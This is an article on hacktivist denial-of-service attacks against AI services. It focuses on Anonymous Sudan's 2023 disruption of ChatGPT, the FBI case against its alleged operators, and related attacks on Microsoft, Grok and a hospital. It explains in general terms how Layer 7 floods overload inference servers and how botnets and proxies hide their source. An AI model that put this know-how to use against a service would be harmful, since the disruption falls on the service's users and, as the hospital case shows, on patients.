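# Hacktivist Attacks on AI Companies and Services

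## Hacktivists, denial-of-service attacks and AI services

Hacktivism, a blend of "hack" and "activism", means attacking computer systems for a political or social cause. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a study of hacktivists and online misinformation, traces the word to 1996, when a member of the Texas hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow used it in an email to the group's mailing list. Hacktivists mostly run distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic so that ordinary users cannot reach it. They have also leaked documents, defaced websites and, in a few cases, tampered with industrial machinery. Their targets now include companies that offer artificial intelligence over the internet. In the best-known case, a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed to have knocked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT offline in November 2023.

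### Who counts as a hacktivist

The definition depends on the motive attackers claim, which may be false. Cybercriminals seeking money and state operators working for a government can both claim a political cause on Telegram. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), calls posing as a hacktivist "faketivism". Its example is Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a supposed volunteer group that the Russian state-linked hacking team Sandworm operated. Hacktivist groups also commonly turn to crime. KillSecurity started as a pro-Russia hacktivist group and in June 2024 launched a platform that supplies ransomware to other criminals. ENISA assesses Keymous+, one of the most active groups in Europe, as an opportunistic group for hire.

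*From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson et al., 2025) plots each group's actions by how closely they fit its home state's aims and how much harm they do, rather than giving each group a single label. The harm scale runs from nuisance through disruption and destabilization to harm to life. The paper separately considers whether the state tolerates, influences, supports or controls the group. This separation is sensible because outsiders can see alignment but usually cannot see state involvement. The paper blurs the two slightly when it treats the pro-Russian group NoName057(16)'s open alignment with Moscow as a hint of a deeper connection. The alignment may be a hint, but sincere supporters without such a connection would show it too.

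Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Anonymous Sudan presented itself as a hacktivist gang fighting from Africa for oppressed Muslims, while leading researchers believed it had links to Russia because its targets matched the Kremlin's priorities. American prosecutors later charged the group's alleged operators, and their case has made much of that speculation outdated.

The line between denial-of-service attacks and lawful protest is hard to draw. In a "virtual sit-in", many people load the same web page at once to slow it down. *Hacktivists* (2012) collects the legal arguments. Kreimer thought the tactic was probably about as legal as shouting until nobody can hold a conversation. Samuel thought it might be a legal version of a DDoS attack, and Klang objected that prosecuting such attacks as terrorism damages civil rights. Some hackers disagreed, including Oxblood Ruffin, founder of an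 offshoot of Cult of the Dead Cow, who argued that denial of service should not count as hacktivism at all. The sit-in comparison depends on each participant choosing to take part, so it does not cover one operator using ten thousand hijacked devices.

### Two ways to flood a service

*Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, distinguishes denial-of-service attacks from a single source from distributed attacks, which come from many sources and are therefore harder to block and trace. Engineers also classify attacks by "layer", using a standard model that divides network communication into seven levels, from the physical cable (Layer 1) to the application (Layer 7).

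A network-layer flood overloads the target's connection or network equipment with traffic, which defenders measure in bits or packets per second. Some floods rely on volume alone, while others exploit weaknesses in the Layer 3 and 4 protocols that machines use to address each other and open connections. The content of the traffic hardly matters, and much of it is recognisable junk, so defence mostly means having more capacity than the attacker or hiring a company that does.

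An application-layer, or Layer 7, attack sends requests that look like normal use, such as page loads, searches or logins. Each request makes the service do work that takes a lot of computing power, so far less traffic can be enough to overwhelm it. The defender has to distinguish attackers from customers, and mistakes let bots through or block paying users. CISA notes that attackers can also combine methods.

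### The path of a chatbot request

When someone types a question into a chatbot's website, the question must first cross the internet to the provider's network. A network-layer flood can block it by filling the link to that network with traffic.

The next layer is a traffic filter, which many companies rent. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025), who runs Cloudflare, describes how its filter handles a request. The encrypted connection ends at an outer layer. A central proxy then applies each customer's firewall and DDoS rules, and a machine-learning model scores how likely the request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare fetches an answer from stored copies or the customer's own servers only after these checks. A good filter discards most of a flood, but it can also break. On November 18, an oversized configuration file crashed the bot-scoring software, and much of Cloudflare's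 traffic failed for about three hours with no attacker involved.

The service then checks who is making the request. Website users log in, while developers' programs, which reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), send a key. A login page must accept requests from anyone, which makes it a natural target. During Cloudflare's recovery, a backlog of login attempts, increased by retries, accidentally overwhelmed its customer dashboard for most of an hour.

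The databases that store accounts and other records can be a bottleneck even at a large company. In *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, OpenAI engineer Zhang (2026) explains that one of the company's core databases has a single primary server for all writes and nearly 50 copies for reading. Zhang has repeatedly seen a jump in load slow down queries until requests time out. Users and programs then retry, which raises the load further and may affect all of ChatGPT and the API. Real customers caused the database's only incident of the highest severity in twelve months, when over 100 million people signed up within a week of an image generator's launch and write traffic rose more than tenfold. Attackers posing as customers would strain the same database. OpenAI limits request rates at four levels, from the application down to the individual database query, to stop such surges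 from spreading.

Finally, the question reaches the model. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe Microsoft's system for this stage in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer looks for graphics processors (GPUs) with spare capacity, groups requests into batches and caps the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. An inference engine then runs the trained model to produce the answer, a process called inference. A Layer 7 attack is most effective for the effort involved at this stage, because a question of a few hundred bytes can keep a GPU busy for many seconds while the model writes its reply token by token. Once the queue is full, new questions wait until they time out, even if the network link is nearly idle.

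This last stage also often fails without an attack. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 and traced about 60% to the inference engine; timeouts made up about 40% of those. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also from Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause. Part of the disagreement may come from how incidents are classified, since Ranganathan and colleagues attribute exhausted resources to the engine and capacity shortages to infrastructure. Ranganathan and colleagues also found that about 96% of incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which one model or service answers. A flood of requests aimed at one model therefore need not take down the others if they share few upstream systems.

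### Where the traffic comes from

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, that an attacker controls together. The owners seldom notice the hijacking. Attacks from a botnet are hard to block because the traffic comes from so many devices, and the addresses in the target's logs are those of the hijacked devices rather than the attacker's.

Open proxies are third-party machines that forward strangers' traffic. They do little to amplify an attack, but they hide its origin and let one attacker's requests arrive from thousands of addresses. This helps in Layer 7 attacks, where a filter would quickly block a single address sending many requests.

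Attackers can rent servers from hosting companies. These servers have fast connections, so a handful can send as much traffic as a great many hacked cameras. However, the hosting company has a record of the customer and can switch the servers off. A group can also send requests from rented servers through open proxies, which is one reason it is hard to identify attackers from a list of attacking addresses. Some groups also recruit volunteers who lend their own machines.

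### Blocking a service and breaking into it

A DDoS attack makes a service unavailable without exposing its confidential data, because the attacker sends requests through the same public interface as other users and gets ordinary responses or none. Copying private conversations or model weights (the numbers learned in training, which allow whoever has them to run the model) would require a separate intrusion.

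In a recent case outside AI, the social network Bluesky was under a DDoS attack for about a day in April 2026, and a group calling itself 313 Team claimed responsibility on Telegram (Hackread, *Bluesky back online after 24-hour attack allegedly by 313 Team*, 2026). Bluesky did not name the attacker. It said nobody had gained unauthorised access to private user data, SQ Magazine reported. A second major attack followed in August, and a group again claimed responsibility (Ofonagoro, *Bluesky Hit by Second Major DDoS Attack in Months*, 2026).

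A DDoS attack can distract defenders while someone breaks in elsewhere. Hacktivists seem unlikely to use most of their DDoS attacks this way, although TechTarget says that such attacks are usually a cover for something worse. Of the hacktivist incidents in ENISA's 2025 report, 91.5% were DDoS attacks, 5.1% were claimed intrusions and 3.4% were data breaches. Groups that seek publicity also have little reason to keep a successful theft quiet.

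### From Anonymous to the Telegram groups

Derbyshire and colleagues divide the history of hacktivism into three eras. From the mid-1980s, groups such as Cult of the Dead Cow and Germany's Chaos Computer Club campaigned for privacy and free access to information. From the mid-2000s, hacktivists turned against governments and corporations, and Anonymous, a loose collective without formal membership, came to represent the period. In December 2010 its supporters flooded the websites of PayPal, Visa and Mastercard, which had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. Many ran the flooding program on their own computers, which arguably made the action a mass protest but also made the participants easy to trace. Anonymous then went quiet for several years, perhaps because police had arrested leading members, as *Fight Fire with Fire* suggests. The name reappeared during the 2020 protests over the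 killing of George Floyd.

By then many hacktivists had begun campaigning on behalf of governments and nations. Derbyshire and colleagues see this shift clearly in 2014, when groups on both sides claimed attacks during Russia's intervention in Ukraine. Many more people took part after the full invasion of 2022. Within days Ukraine's government called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", whose Telegram channel offered guides and tools and drew more than 200,000 subscribers, according to *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022). Telegram gave such groups a place to recruit, announce targets and claim results publicly.

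In the year to mid-2025, at least 88 groups claimed attacks on organisations in the EU, and ENISA attributes 79% of the incidents it recorded to hacktivists. NoName057(16) claimed nearly two thirds of the claimed attacks. Many other groups appeared after a political event and vanished within weeks. Groups with different causes also formed alliances, such as the Holy League of July 2024, which reportedly included 70 pro-Russia and pro-Palestinian groups. When Telegram removed more than 60 hacktivist aliases in early 2025, groups moved to private rooms, X and other platforms.

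These attacks caused very little disruption. ENISA could confirm slowdowns or disruptions in only about 1.5% of attacks by Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, the two groups with slightly higher success rates than the rest, and almost no outages from NoName057(16). Victims do not report every outage, so the true rates are probably higher, but underreporting would have to be widespread to change the overall finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacktivist-Driven DDoS Dominates Attacks on Public Sector* describes another ENISA study, of 586 incidents in public administration, in which hacktivists accounted for 63% of incidents but criminals and state actors did more damage. Some attacks have had more serious effects. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, interfered with industrial controllers and left 180 customers of one facility without water for two days.

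### Why AI companies became targets

In Europe, most of the attacks that hacktivists claim are still against ministries and town halls. But far more people notice when ChatGPT is down than when a municipal website is, which makes it an attractive target for groups that want attention. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million weekly users and reports that users filed roughly 68,000 complaints about the chatbot on a single day in December 2025.

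Hacktivists justify attacks on AI services on political grounds. Anonymous Sudan said it chose OpenAI partly because the company is American and partly because of its alleged cooperation with Israel, SecurityWeek reported. Unlike a bank, a chatbot talks about politics, so hacktivists can also object to what it says. Anonymous Sudan demanded an end to what it called ChatGPT's dehumanizing views of Palestinians, according to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT*.

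AI services go down often enough that a group can claim an outage it had nothing to do with. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of figures from the measurement company Ookla, counts days when complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. Four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them at Anthropic's Claude. The summary links these problems to rapid growth, demand surges and model updates.

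So a claim of an attack made at the same hour as an outage does little to prove that the group caused it, and the other evidence also has gaps. Attackers' posts show what a group wants people to believe, and much of ENISA's count rests on such claims. Companies know more, but they publish little and sometimes guess wrong at first. OpenAI's November 2023 notice, reproduced in Paganini's *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services* (2023), described traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack" but named nobody. Cloudflare's engineers initially mistook the effects of their own faulty file for a huge attack, partly because their separately hosted status page happened to fail at the same time. Complaint trackers record that users had trouble but not the cause. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, the providers identified no common cause, according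 to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Network measurements can show which machines sent traffic but not who ordered it. Court files can name people and quote their messages, but an indictment is only one side's untested case. In studies of takedowns, the effect of an arrest is hard to separate from other changes in the same month. Security firms' reports on intrusions and state links often have the best technical detail, but these firms sell protection and keep some of their evidence private. Laboratory experiments can measure the load a hostile request puts on a model server, but the server is usually undefended.

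## The November 2023 attack on ChatGPT

ChatGPT failed three times in little more than a day in November 2023, and OpenAI publicly linked only the last failure to an attack. Press accounts tended to conflate the three. Kovacs's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reported that OpenAI had attributed all of them to a DDoS attack. OpenAI's status entries list them separately, which matters because Anonymous Sudan's claims and the later American court case fit some of the outages better than others.

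The outages came just after OpenAI's first developer conference, on Monday, November 6. The company announced a new model there, GPT-4 Turbo, and a tool that let customers build their own versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, so a surge of real customers was a plausible explanation for the outages.

### Tuesday evening

OpenAI announced at 7:52 p.m. Pacific time on November 7 that it was investigating a partial outage of ChatGPT and its API. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Partial outage across ChatGPT and the API* (2023), has a copy of the status entry. By 8:33 engineers had tried a couple of countermeasures and were still looking for the cause, and at 8:47 they reported a fix. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* reports that the disruption lasted about two and a half hours. OpenAI did not explain the outage.

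Some developers stayed locked out for hours longer. Their programs ran on shared cloud platforms and kept getting an error that means "too many requests", although the developers were well below their limits and other people's requests went through. One guessed that something was blocking requests by internet address. Two posted the full error responses, which specified waits of about 22 and 21 hours before trying again. If these were 24-hour blocks, they began at about 7:34 and 7:59 p.m., one before and one after OpenAI's first notice.

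A filter may have started blocking busy shared addresses just as the trouble began. Hostile traffic could have triggered it, but so could a surge of real customers. This is weak evidence that an attack was already under way on Tuesday evening, and somewhat better evidence that the defences, which seem to have blocked paying customers, caused part of the downtime.

### The major outage

The worst failure began at 5:42 the next morning. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023), a copy of the company's status entry, shows that OpenAI was investigating by 5:54 and had found a problem by 6:50. Errors affected all services for 94 minutes, until 7:16, which matches the headline of Engadget's *ChatGPT was down for more than 90 minutes* (2023). OpenAI wrote that it had "identified the problem and implemented a fix", but did not describe the problem or mention an attack.

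Products that businesses had built on OpenAI's models partly stopped working. Forethought's *OpenAI service down that partially impacts certain services* (2023) lists the effects on one company's customer-service software. Its assistant could not generate responses, its newer email product stopped sending replies to customers, and people who typed questions into its chat widget got a connection error. An older email product kept working.

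The BBC reporter Joe Tidy wrote that day that Anonymous Sudan started posting about its attack as the servers went down (quoted in Search Engine Journal, 2023). Croft (2023) reports that the first claims appeared on a Telegram channel under the name Skynet, and that Anonymous Sudan then reposted them. Croft took Skynet for a separate group, but American prosecutors treat it as a name for Anonymous Sudan's attack tool.

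Most of the screenshots in these posts prove little, because anyone could have collected them during the outage. They showed ChatGPT timing out, a spike of complaints on the outage tracker Downdetector, and OpenAI's status page. One image, however, showed a command window with the word "overload" in it. Peterson reports in *Affidavit*, the FBI's sworn statement in support of an arrest warrant, that a cooperating witness later bought access to the group's tool, and that the seller recommended a method with the same name for attacks on platforms as large as Google and Amazon. The group was therefore probably showing its real tool, but a screenshot cannot establish that someone ran the command against OpenAI before the outage began.

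It is unclear when the group published a longer post listing its reasons for choosing OpenAI. TechRadar gives the time as 15:05 Pacific, hours after the service had recovered. But TechRadar is a British outlet and may have meant 15:05 in London, which was 7:05 a.m. in California, when ChatGPT was still down. That would fit Tidy's observation better.

The group also wanted OpenAI to confirm the attack. It told the company to "learn from Microsoft", whose services it had attacked in June and which it had accused of passing off the damage as a technical fault. It wrote that it would "force you to admit it's a DDoS attack". Croft quoted this post before OpenAI had said anything about an attack, so the group gave that explanation first. The timing gives its claim only limited support, since a group known for DDoS attacks would presumably have called any outage it claimed a DDoS attack.

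### From heavy demand to a DDoS notice

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on November 8 that use of the new features was "far outpacing our expectations" and had delayed the launch of customers' custom chatbots. He added that "there will likely be service instability in the short term due to load". CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Attributes ChatGPT Outages to a DDoS Attack* (2023) and other press accounts treated this as Altman's explanation for the outages. The post reads more like a forecast. Altman did not say that demand had caused that morning's failure, though readers could hardly avoid inferring that it had.

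Demand was a reasonable first guess. According to The Stack, when ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's engineers mistook the rush of legitimate users for a DDoS attack. Outsiders could not distinguish the two from the error messages many users saw, which said that ChatGPT was "at capacity", because either could overload the service.

OpenAI opened a new incident at 12:03 p.m. on November 8, nearly five hours after the major outage ended. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) records a fix at 12:41, but at 5:23 p.m. the services were still failing on and off. At 7:49 p.m. the company said it was dealing with "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 1:21 p.m. on November 9, a little over 25 hours after opening it, though the actual downtime was shorter because the failures were intermittent.

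OpenAI applied this notice only to the afternoon incident, not to the 94-minute outage that morning. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT outage confirmed as DDoS attack* (2023) presented the notice as confirmation of the group's claim. INCIBE's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, went further and dated the attacks from November 7. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023) was more careful, noting that OpenAI's technical trouble had begun about 24 hours before the notice and that the cause of the early part was unclear. OpenAI may well have believed that one attack caused all the trouble, but it did not say so in its status entries, and it named no attacker.

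Two rival chatbots also had problems on November 8. Google apologised for "hiccups" in Bard, and Anthropic's Claude turned users away because of "unexpected capacity constraints", as PYMNTS reported. CPO Magazine calls Claude's trouble a suspected DDoS attack but gives no evidence. It seems more likely that ChatGPT users looking for a substitute put an unexpected load on Claude.

### What prosecutors alleged

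The court file supplies evidence from the attackers' side. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), which charges two Sudanese nationals, prosecutors list 145 "overt acts", meaning steps that they say members took to carry out a conspiracy. Four concern OpenAI:

- Overt Act 62 alleges DDoS attacks through Anonymous Sudan's server against OpenAI's servers from November 7 through November 8, "causing significant disruption" to ChatGPT.
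- Overt Act 63 describes a Telegram post on November 8 claiming the attack and noting that some ChatGPT functions had stopped working.
- Overt Act 64 quotes a post from the same day that the link to ChatGPT was "completely dead now worldwide".
- Overt Act 65 quotes the demand that OpenAI admit to a DDoS attack.

The last three establish what the group posted, which the press had already reported. Overt Act 62 is more important because it ties the attack to a server and dates its start to November 7, before any of the Telegram claims that the press quoted. This makes it more likely that the group also caused Tuesday evening's partial outage.

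However, prosecutors gave no hours, and the dates depend on the time zone. They used Universal Time for an attack on Israeli alert apps. If they also used it for OpenAI, the attack began before 4 p.m. in California on November 7, nearly four hours before the first status notice, and ended by 4 p.m. the next day, before OpenAI posted its DDoS notice. The dates fit the outages much better if they are in Pacific time. Prosecutors also dated all the acts "on or about" the days given, so the mismatch may not be significant.

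It is unclear how much evidence supports the OpenAI allegation. Peterson, the FBI agent who investigated the group, searched its servers and matched attacks in the administrator's records to "many" of those it had claimed on Telegram, but does not say whether the OpenAI attack was one of them. For Microsoft and PayPal, Peterson cites interviews with employees who described the damage. In the paragraph on OpenAI, Peterson cites no interview and says only that the attack caused intermittent outages. The three charges that concern individual victims name Microsoft, Riot Games and the Cedars-Sinai hospital. OpenAI appears only in the broader conspiracy charge.

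Even so, the group, OpenAI and prosecutors all describe a DDoS attack in the same two days, and the prosecutors had access to the group's server as well as its posts. Anonymous Sudan therefore probably attacked OpenAI and disrupted ChatGPT. It probably also caused the major outage, given the dates in the indictment and how quickly the group posted, but OpenAI never confirmed that.

Prosecutors allege that on November 9 the group's server attacked Cloudflare, the company that filtered OpenAI's traffic. The error responses that developers had posted on Tuesday night came through Cloudflare. Anonymous Sudan mocked the company for failing to protect its own main site. Cloudflare said the site was soon back and that nothing critical had been affected, according to Cyber Daily.

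### What remains unknown

Neither OpenAI nor the prosecutors published a figure for the traffic. In September 2023 the group had boasted that it was preparing to handle more than 100 million requests per second, but that doesn't show how much traffic reached OpenAI in November.

OpenAI did not identify the component that failed. Users reported trouble signing in, errors when saving chats and "bad gateway" messages, which appear when one server gets no valid answer from the server behind it. Because the website and the API failed together, the weak point was probably something they shared, such as the traffic filter or a database, rather than the machines running any one model. The public evidence does not show whether the attackers made the models do heavy computation or never reached them.

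It is also unknown how much of the downtime came from the attack and how much from demand. Nor is it clear whether the attack caused the outage that OpenAI (2023) recorded on November 12, when ChatGPT, the API and two other services were inaccessible for about 47 minutes. The company said it had found the root cause and did not mention an attack. Uptime figures in CPO Magazine, 99.65% for ChatGPT and 99.76% for the API, give a rough upper limit on the downtime. If they cover the 90 days that OpenAI's status page displayed, ChatGPT was down for about seven and a half hours in that period and the API for about five, including outages unrelated to Anonymous Sudan.

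There is no sign that the attackers obtained user data. OpenAI told CNN that no user information was compromised (Kelly, 2023, *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*), though no outside investigator appears to have checked this. Other evidence also suggests that no data was taken. Prosecutors allege only DDoS attacks against OpenAI, although they say the group claimed to have stolen data from other victims. In its posts about OpenAI, as quoted in the press, the group boasted of errors and downtime but never of stolen files. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT* raised the possibility of a hidden theft but offered no evidence of one.

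### The claims of December 2023

Anonymous Sudan targeted OpenAI again in mid-December, with more specific demands. It wrote on Telegram that it would keep attacking ChatGPT until the chatbot changed its views of Palestinians and OpenAI fired Tal Broda, its head of research platform, who had posted in support of Israel during the war with Hamas. Peterson places this ultimatum in November, alongside the first attack, but press reports from the time date it to December.

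Axios reported that the accompanying outage made ChatGPT intermittently unavailable for around 40 minutes early on Thursday, December 14, and that the group claimed responsibility during it. An OpenAI status entry, probably for the same outage, shows raised error rates on ChatGPT from 12:14 to 12:54 a.m. Pacific time. The company wrote that it had fixed "the underlying cause" and did not mention hostile traffic. Business Insider dates the group's post to December 13, which would put it before the outage, so the group may have posted more than once or one of the dates may be wrong.

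OpenAI gave no reason for the outage and did not answer Axios's questions about the claim. Broda did not respond to Business Insider. Neither outlet reported that OpenAI made any concession.

The evidence for this attack is much thinner than for November's. The group's claim coincided with the outage, but OpenAI posted no DDoS notice, and the indictment lists no overt act against OpenAI in December. Prosecutors do allege that the group's server attacked the websites and login portals of Dubai's airport on the same day, December 14. Their list covers only some of the group's attacks, so the omission does not rule out the group's involvement. The list does include an attack on another AI company, Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok chatbot API was allegedly targeted on January 6, 2024.

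## Court records on who ran Anonymous Sudan

Most of the public evidence on who ran Anonymous Sudan comes from an FBI affidavit and an indictment in a US criminal case. Peterson swore the affidavit by telephone before a magistrate judge on March 20, 2024, to obtain a warrant to arrest Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer on one conspiracy charge. The indictment, which the US Department of Justice made public on October 16, 2024, adds three charges against Ahmed Omer, then 22, and accuses his brother Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, then 27, of joining the conspiracy. No court is known to have tried either man.

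### Five people and their alleged jobs

Prosecutors describe a group of at least five people. Ahmed Omer, who used the name WilfordCEO online, allegedly ran it day to day, setting up servers, directing attacks, posting on Telegram and negotiating with customers who wanted to rent the attack tool. Alaa Omer allegedly wrote code that let the group's servers communicate with each other. The other three appear only as "unindicted co-conspirators", meaning people prosecutors consider part of the plot but did not charge in this indictment. Prosecutors say one helped Ahmed Omer run the servers, launch attacks and write posts, another developed the tool set called Skynet, and the third acted as spokesperson. The grand jury knew the identities of the first two, but prosecutors do not claim that it knew the spokesperson's. Peterson mentions a spokesperson called "Crush", who may be the same person.

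The helper's alleged work included seeking publicity. In January 2024, after the group claimed an attack on a telecom provider in Chad, someone emailed NetBlocks, a company that monitors internet connectivity, asking it to report the disruption. A second email, from someone claiming to be a journalist, named Anonymous Sudan as the cause. Prosecutors attribute both emails to the helper "or another co-conspirator".

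Only one of the 145 overt acts names Alaa Omer. It concerns software that ran on several of the group's servers, with a comment that said it was made for "Ahmed's server" and "coded with love" by "Alaa Sala". Prosecutors do not accuse him of launching any attack himself. CrowdStrike, a security firm, credits him with developing the tools that ran on the attack servers, whereas the indictment credits the unnamed developer with Skynet. Both accounts may be right if the brothers combined Alaa's code with someone else's tool.

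Ahmed Omer's alleged private messages link him to the attacks more closely than the public Telegram posts do, since any administrator of the channels could have written those. In April 2023 he told another user that he needed to take Google down but couldn't, and asked for help. Someone only pretending to run the group would have had little reason to admit that failure in private. In May he offered to pay for the address of a server behind an Israeli alert website. He also sent people screenshots of logs that showed the group's server attacking the FBI, CNN and others.

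### How investigators built the case

Peterson began investigating the group in early 2023. An important lead came from PayPal, which the group first attacked that July. The company investigated and found PayPal accounts that members of Anonymous Sudan had probably used. Peterson obtained records of the email accounts linked to those PayPal accounts, and the records led to several email accounts that Ahmed Omer used.

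Private investigators found another trail in the group's own software. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that Big Pipes, a volunteer group with members from several companies, worked with allies to track the attacks and found one brother's hacker handle in a program on a key server. The handle led to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and to email accounts that the FBI got a warrant to search. The two trails would support each other if they led to the same man independently, but the public record does not show how independent they were.

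In the FBI's undercover purchase, WilfordCEO accepted $600 in bitcoin from the cooperating witness and sent login details for a server. Peterson logged in and recognised the welcome page from screenshots on the group's Telegram channels. The tool then worked in test attacks.

Peterson found source code on the group's servers and a database that listed attacks by user. The database included the undercover account and its test attacks, so Peterson could check at least some of the entries against attacks that the FBI itself had launched. This makes the matches between the administrator's records and the group's Telegram claims much stronger evidence than the posts alone. However, a command log shows only that an account ordered an attack, not who was using the account or whether the target went down.

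Peterson used administrator logins, internet addresses and browsing histories to identify the person behind the account. In one example from the indictment, prosecutors allege that Ahmed Omer opened the website of Red Alert, a rocket-warning service, at about 4:11 Universal Time on October 7, 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel. The group's server began attacking alert services at about 4:14, and a post claiming success appeared at about 4:33. The visit is weak evidence by itself, because many people had reason to look at a rocket-warning site that morning, but the timing fits the rest of the evidence.

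### The interviews of March 20

On the day of the affidavit, Peterson interviewed a sibling of Ahmed Omer, evidently Alaa, who had waived his right to silence. The sibling said he had written back-end code for the tool, but that Ahmed was primarily responsible for it and ran it from a laptop at their shared home in Sudan and elsewhere.

About an hour into the interview, a post on the group's Telegram channel announced that an attack on the United Arab Emirates had started. Peterson asked the sibling to call Ahmed. After the two spoke in Arabic, the sibling said that he had asked Ahmed to stop the attack and that it had stopped. The Telegram post also disappeared.

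Peterson took this as further evidence that Ahmed Omer controlled both the tool and the channel. The deleted post supports that conclusion fairly well. The rest of the evidence is weaker because Peterson does not speak Arabic, relied on the sibling's account of the call, and had not yet verified that the attack took place.

Peterson then interviewed Ahmed Omer, who also waived his rights. According to the affidavit, he admitted to being WilfordCEO and to helping administer both the tool and Anonymous Sudan. If he said this, it establishes who sold the FBI its access, but not who attacked Microsoft, OpenAI or anyone else, because the reported admission covers no particular attack. Peterson reports the admission in one sentence and warns that the affidavit relates conversations only "in substance and in part". A trial court would want the recording or notes, if there are any.

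### The campaign against Microsoft

The group's best-documented attack on a large technology company came five months before the ChatGPT outages. On June 5, 2023, Anonymous Sudan announced a campaign against American companies, citing a remark it attributed to the US secretary of state about a possible invasion of Sudan. It attacked Microsoft's Outlook email service the same day. *Microsoft says disruptions to its services in June were caused by cyberattacks* (Bajak, 2023) reports that complaints on Downdetector peaked at 18,000 shortly after 11 a.m. Eastern time. Microsoft said the attack affected Outlook, Teams, SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business. The group claimed more than an hour and a half of downtime, while CBS News' *Microsoft blames Outlook and cloud outages on cyberattack* cites a Reuters figure of more than two hours.

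Microsoft did not name a cause at first. The group posted a report that Outlook was offline again, and later that day it demanded $1 million to stop the attack and teach Microsoft's security staff how to repel it. Prosecutors do not allege that Microsoft paid.

The attacks continued until June 9. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft discloses detailed analysis of Layer 7 DDoS attacks* (2023) lists the targets in order as Outlook's web portal on June 7, the file-storage service OneDrive on June 8 and then Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. It omits the disruption on June 5, which both Bajak and the prosecutors describe.

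Customers had trouble opening Microsoft's Azure portal, the website where they manage their cloud services, from 15:10 to 17:10 Universal Time on June 9. In a preliminary review, which a Microsoft employee posted on Microsoft Learn's *Azure resource and resource groups not showing up in the Azure Portal* (2023), the company described a sudden spike in web requests that got past its automatic protections, but did not call it an attack. Engineers were investigating within 15 minutes. They blocked some of the traffic, slowed the rest, added servers and restarted those that had failed.

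A week later, Microsoft (2023) attributed the surges in traffic to a group it tracked as Storm-1359, which it thought had probably used rented servers, open proxies and DDoS tools. Computer Weekly reports that Microsoft described the attacks as Layer 7 rather than floods at Layers 3 or 4. Microsoft made the statement two days after a request from the Associated Press, and a spokeswoman confirmed to the agency that Storm-1359 was Anonymous Sudan. Microsoft also said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

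Microsoft did not disclose how many customers had lost service. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Bajak that outsiders could not measure the impact without that figure. He suspected that Microsoft was silent because the impact was large. He may be right, but companies also have other reasons to keep such figures private. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques were not new and one dated from 2009.

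Microsoft employees later told Peterson that the outages had cost millions of dollars, including the time staff spent responding. They also said the attacks had disrupted a data centre in the Los Angeles region. The location matters legally because it ties an attack from abroad to the district where prosecutors brought the case.

Prosecutors allege two more attacks that summer. On July 14 the group posted "Do you think we will forget you?" with links to reports that OneDrive was offline. On July 19 it repeated the question and linked to reports that the Azure portal was down. Both sets of reports came from Check Host, a website that tests whether a service is reachable. The separate charge over Microsoft covers only June.

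### The alleged attack on Grok

The indictment covers the attack on xAI's Grok in one sentence, which alleges that on January 6, 2024, Ahmed Omer or a co-conspirator used the group's server to launch a DDoS attack against api.x.ai. Addresses like this normally serve programs rather than people using browsers, so the target was probably Grok's API.

Prosecutors do not allege that Grok went down, and they give no duration or loss. They also do not quote a Telegram post about the attack, although they cite a boast or a Check Host report for most of the other attacks on well-known targets. The group may not have posted because the attack failed, or prosecutors may have left the post out. The allegation presumably comes from the server's logs, which would be good evidence that the group tried to attack Grok but almost no evidence that the attack had any effect.

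The motive is also unknown. In a post about an earlier attack, the group had demanded that Musk open his Starlink satellite internet service in Sudan, so it may have wanted to put pressure on him again. But it may have chosen xAI simply because the company was well known. Five days before the alleged attack on Grok, the group's server had allegedly attacked Reddit, GitHub, the gaming platform Steam and other well-known services.

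### The attack on Cedars-Sinai

The most serious charge concerns an attack on Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that on February 16, 2024, the group's server attacked the hospital's patient portal and a web page for finding a doctor, among other targets. The hospital had to send emergency patients elsewhere for about eight hours, according to the Justice Department's announcement, quoted in The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure, government agencies*.

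The group claimed responsibility for damage to the hospital, including "any collateral damage". The next day it wrote, "Bomb our hospitals in Gaza, we shut down yours too, eye for eye". Prosecutors also cite a private message from a year earlier in which Ahmed Omer asked how to find all the health sites in one country. These messages could help prosecutors prove that he meant to harm a hospital.

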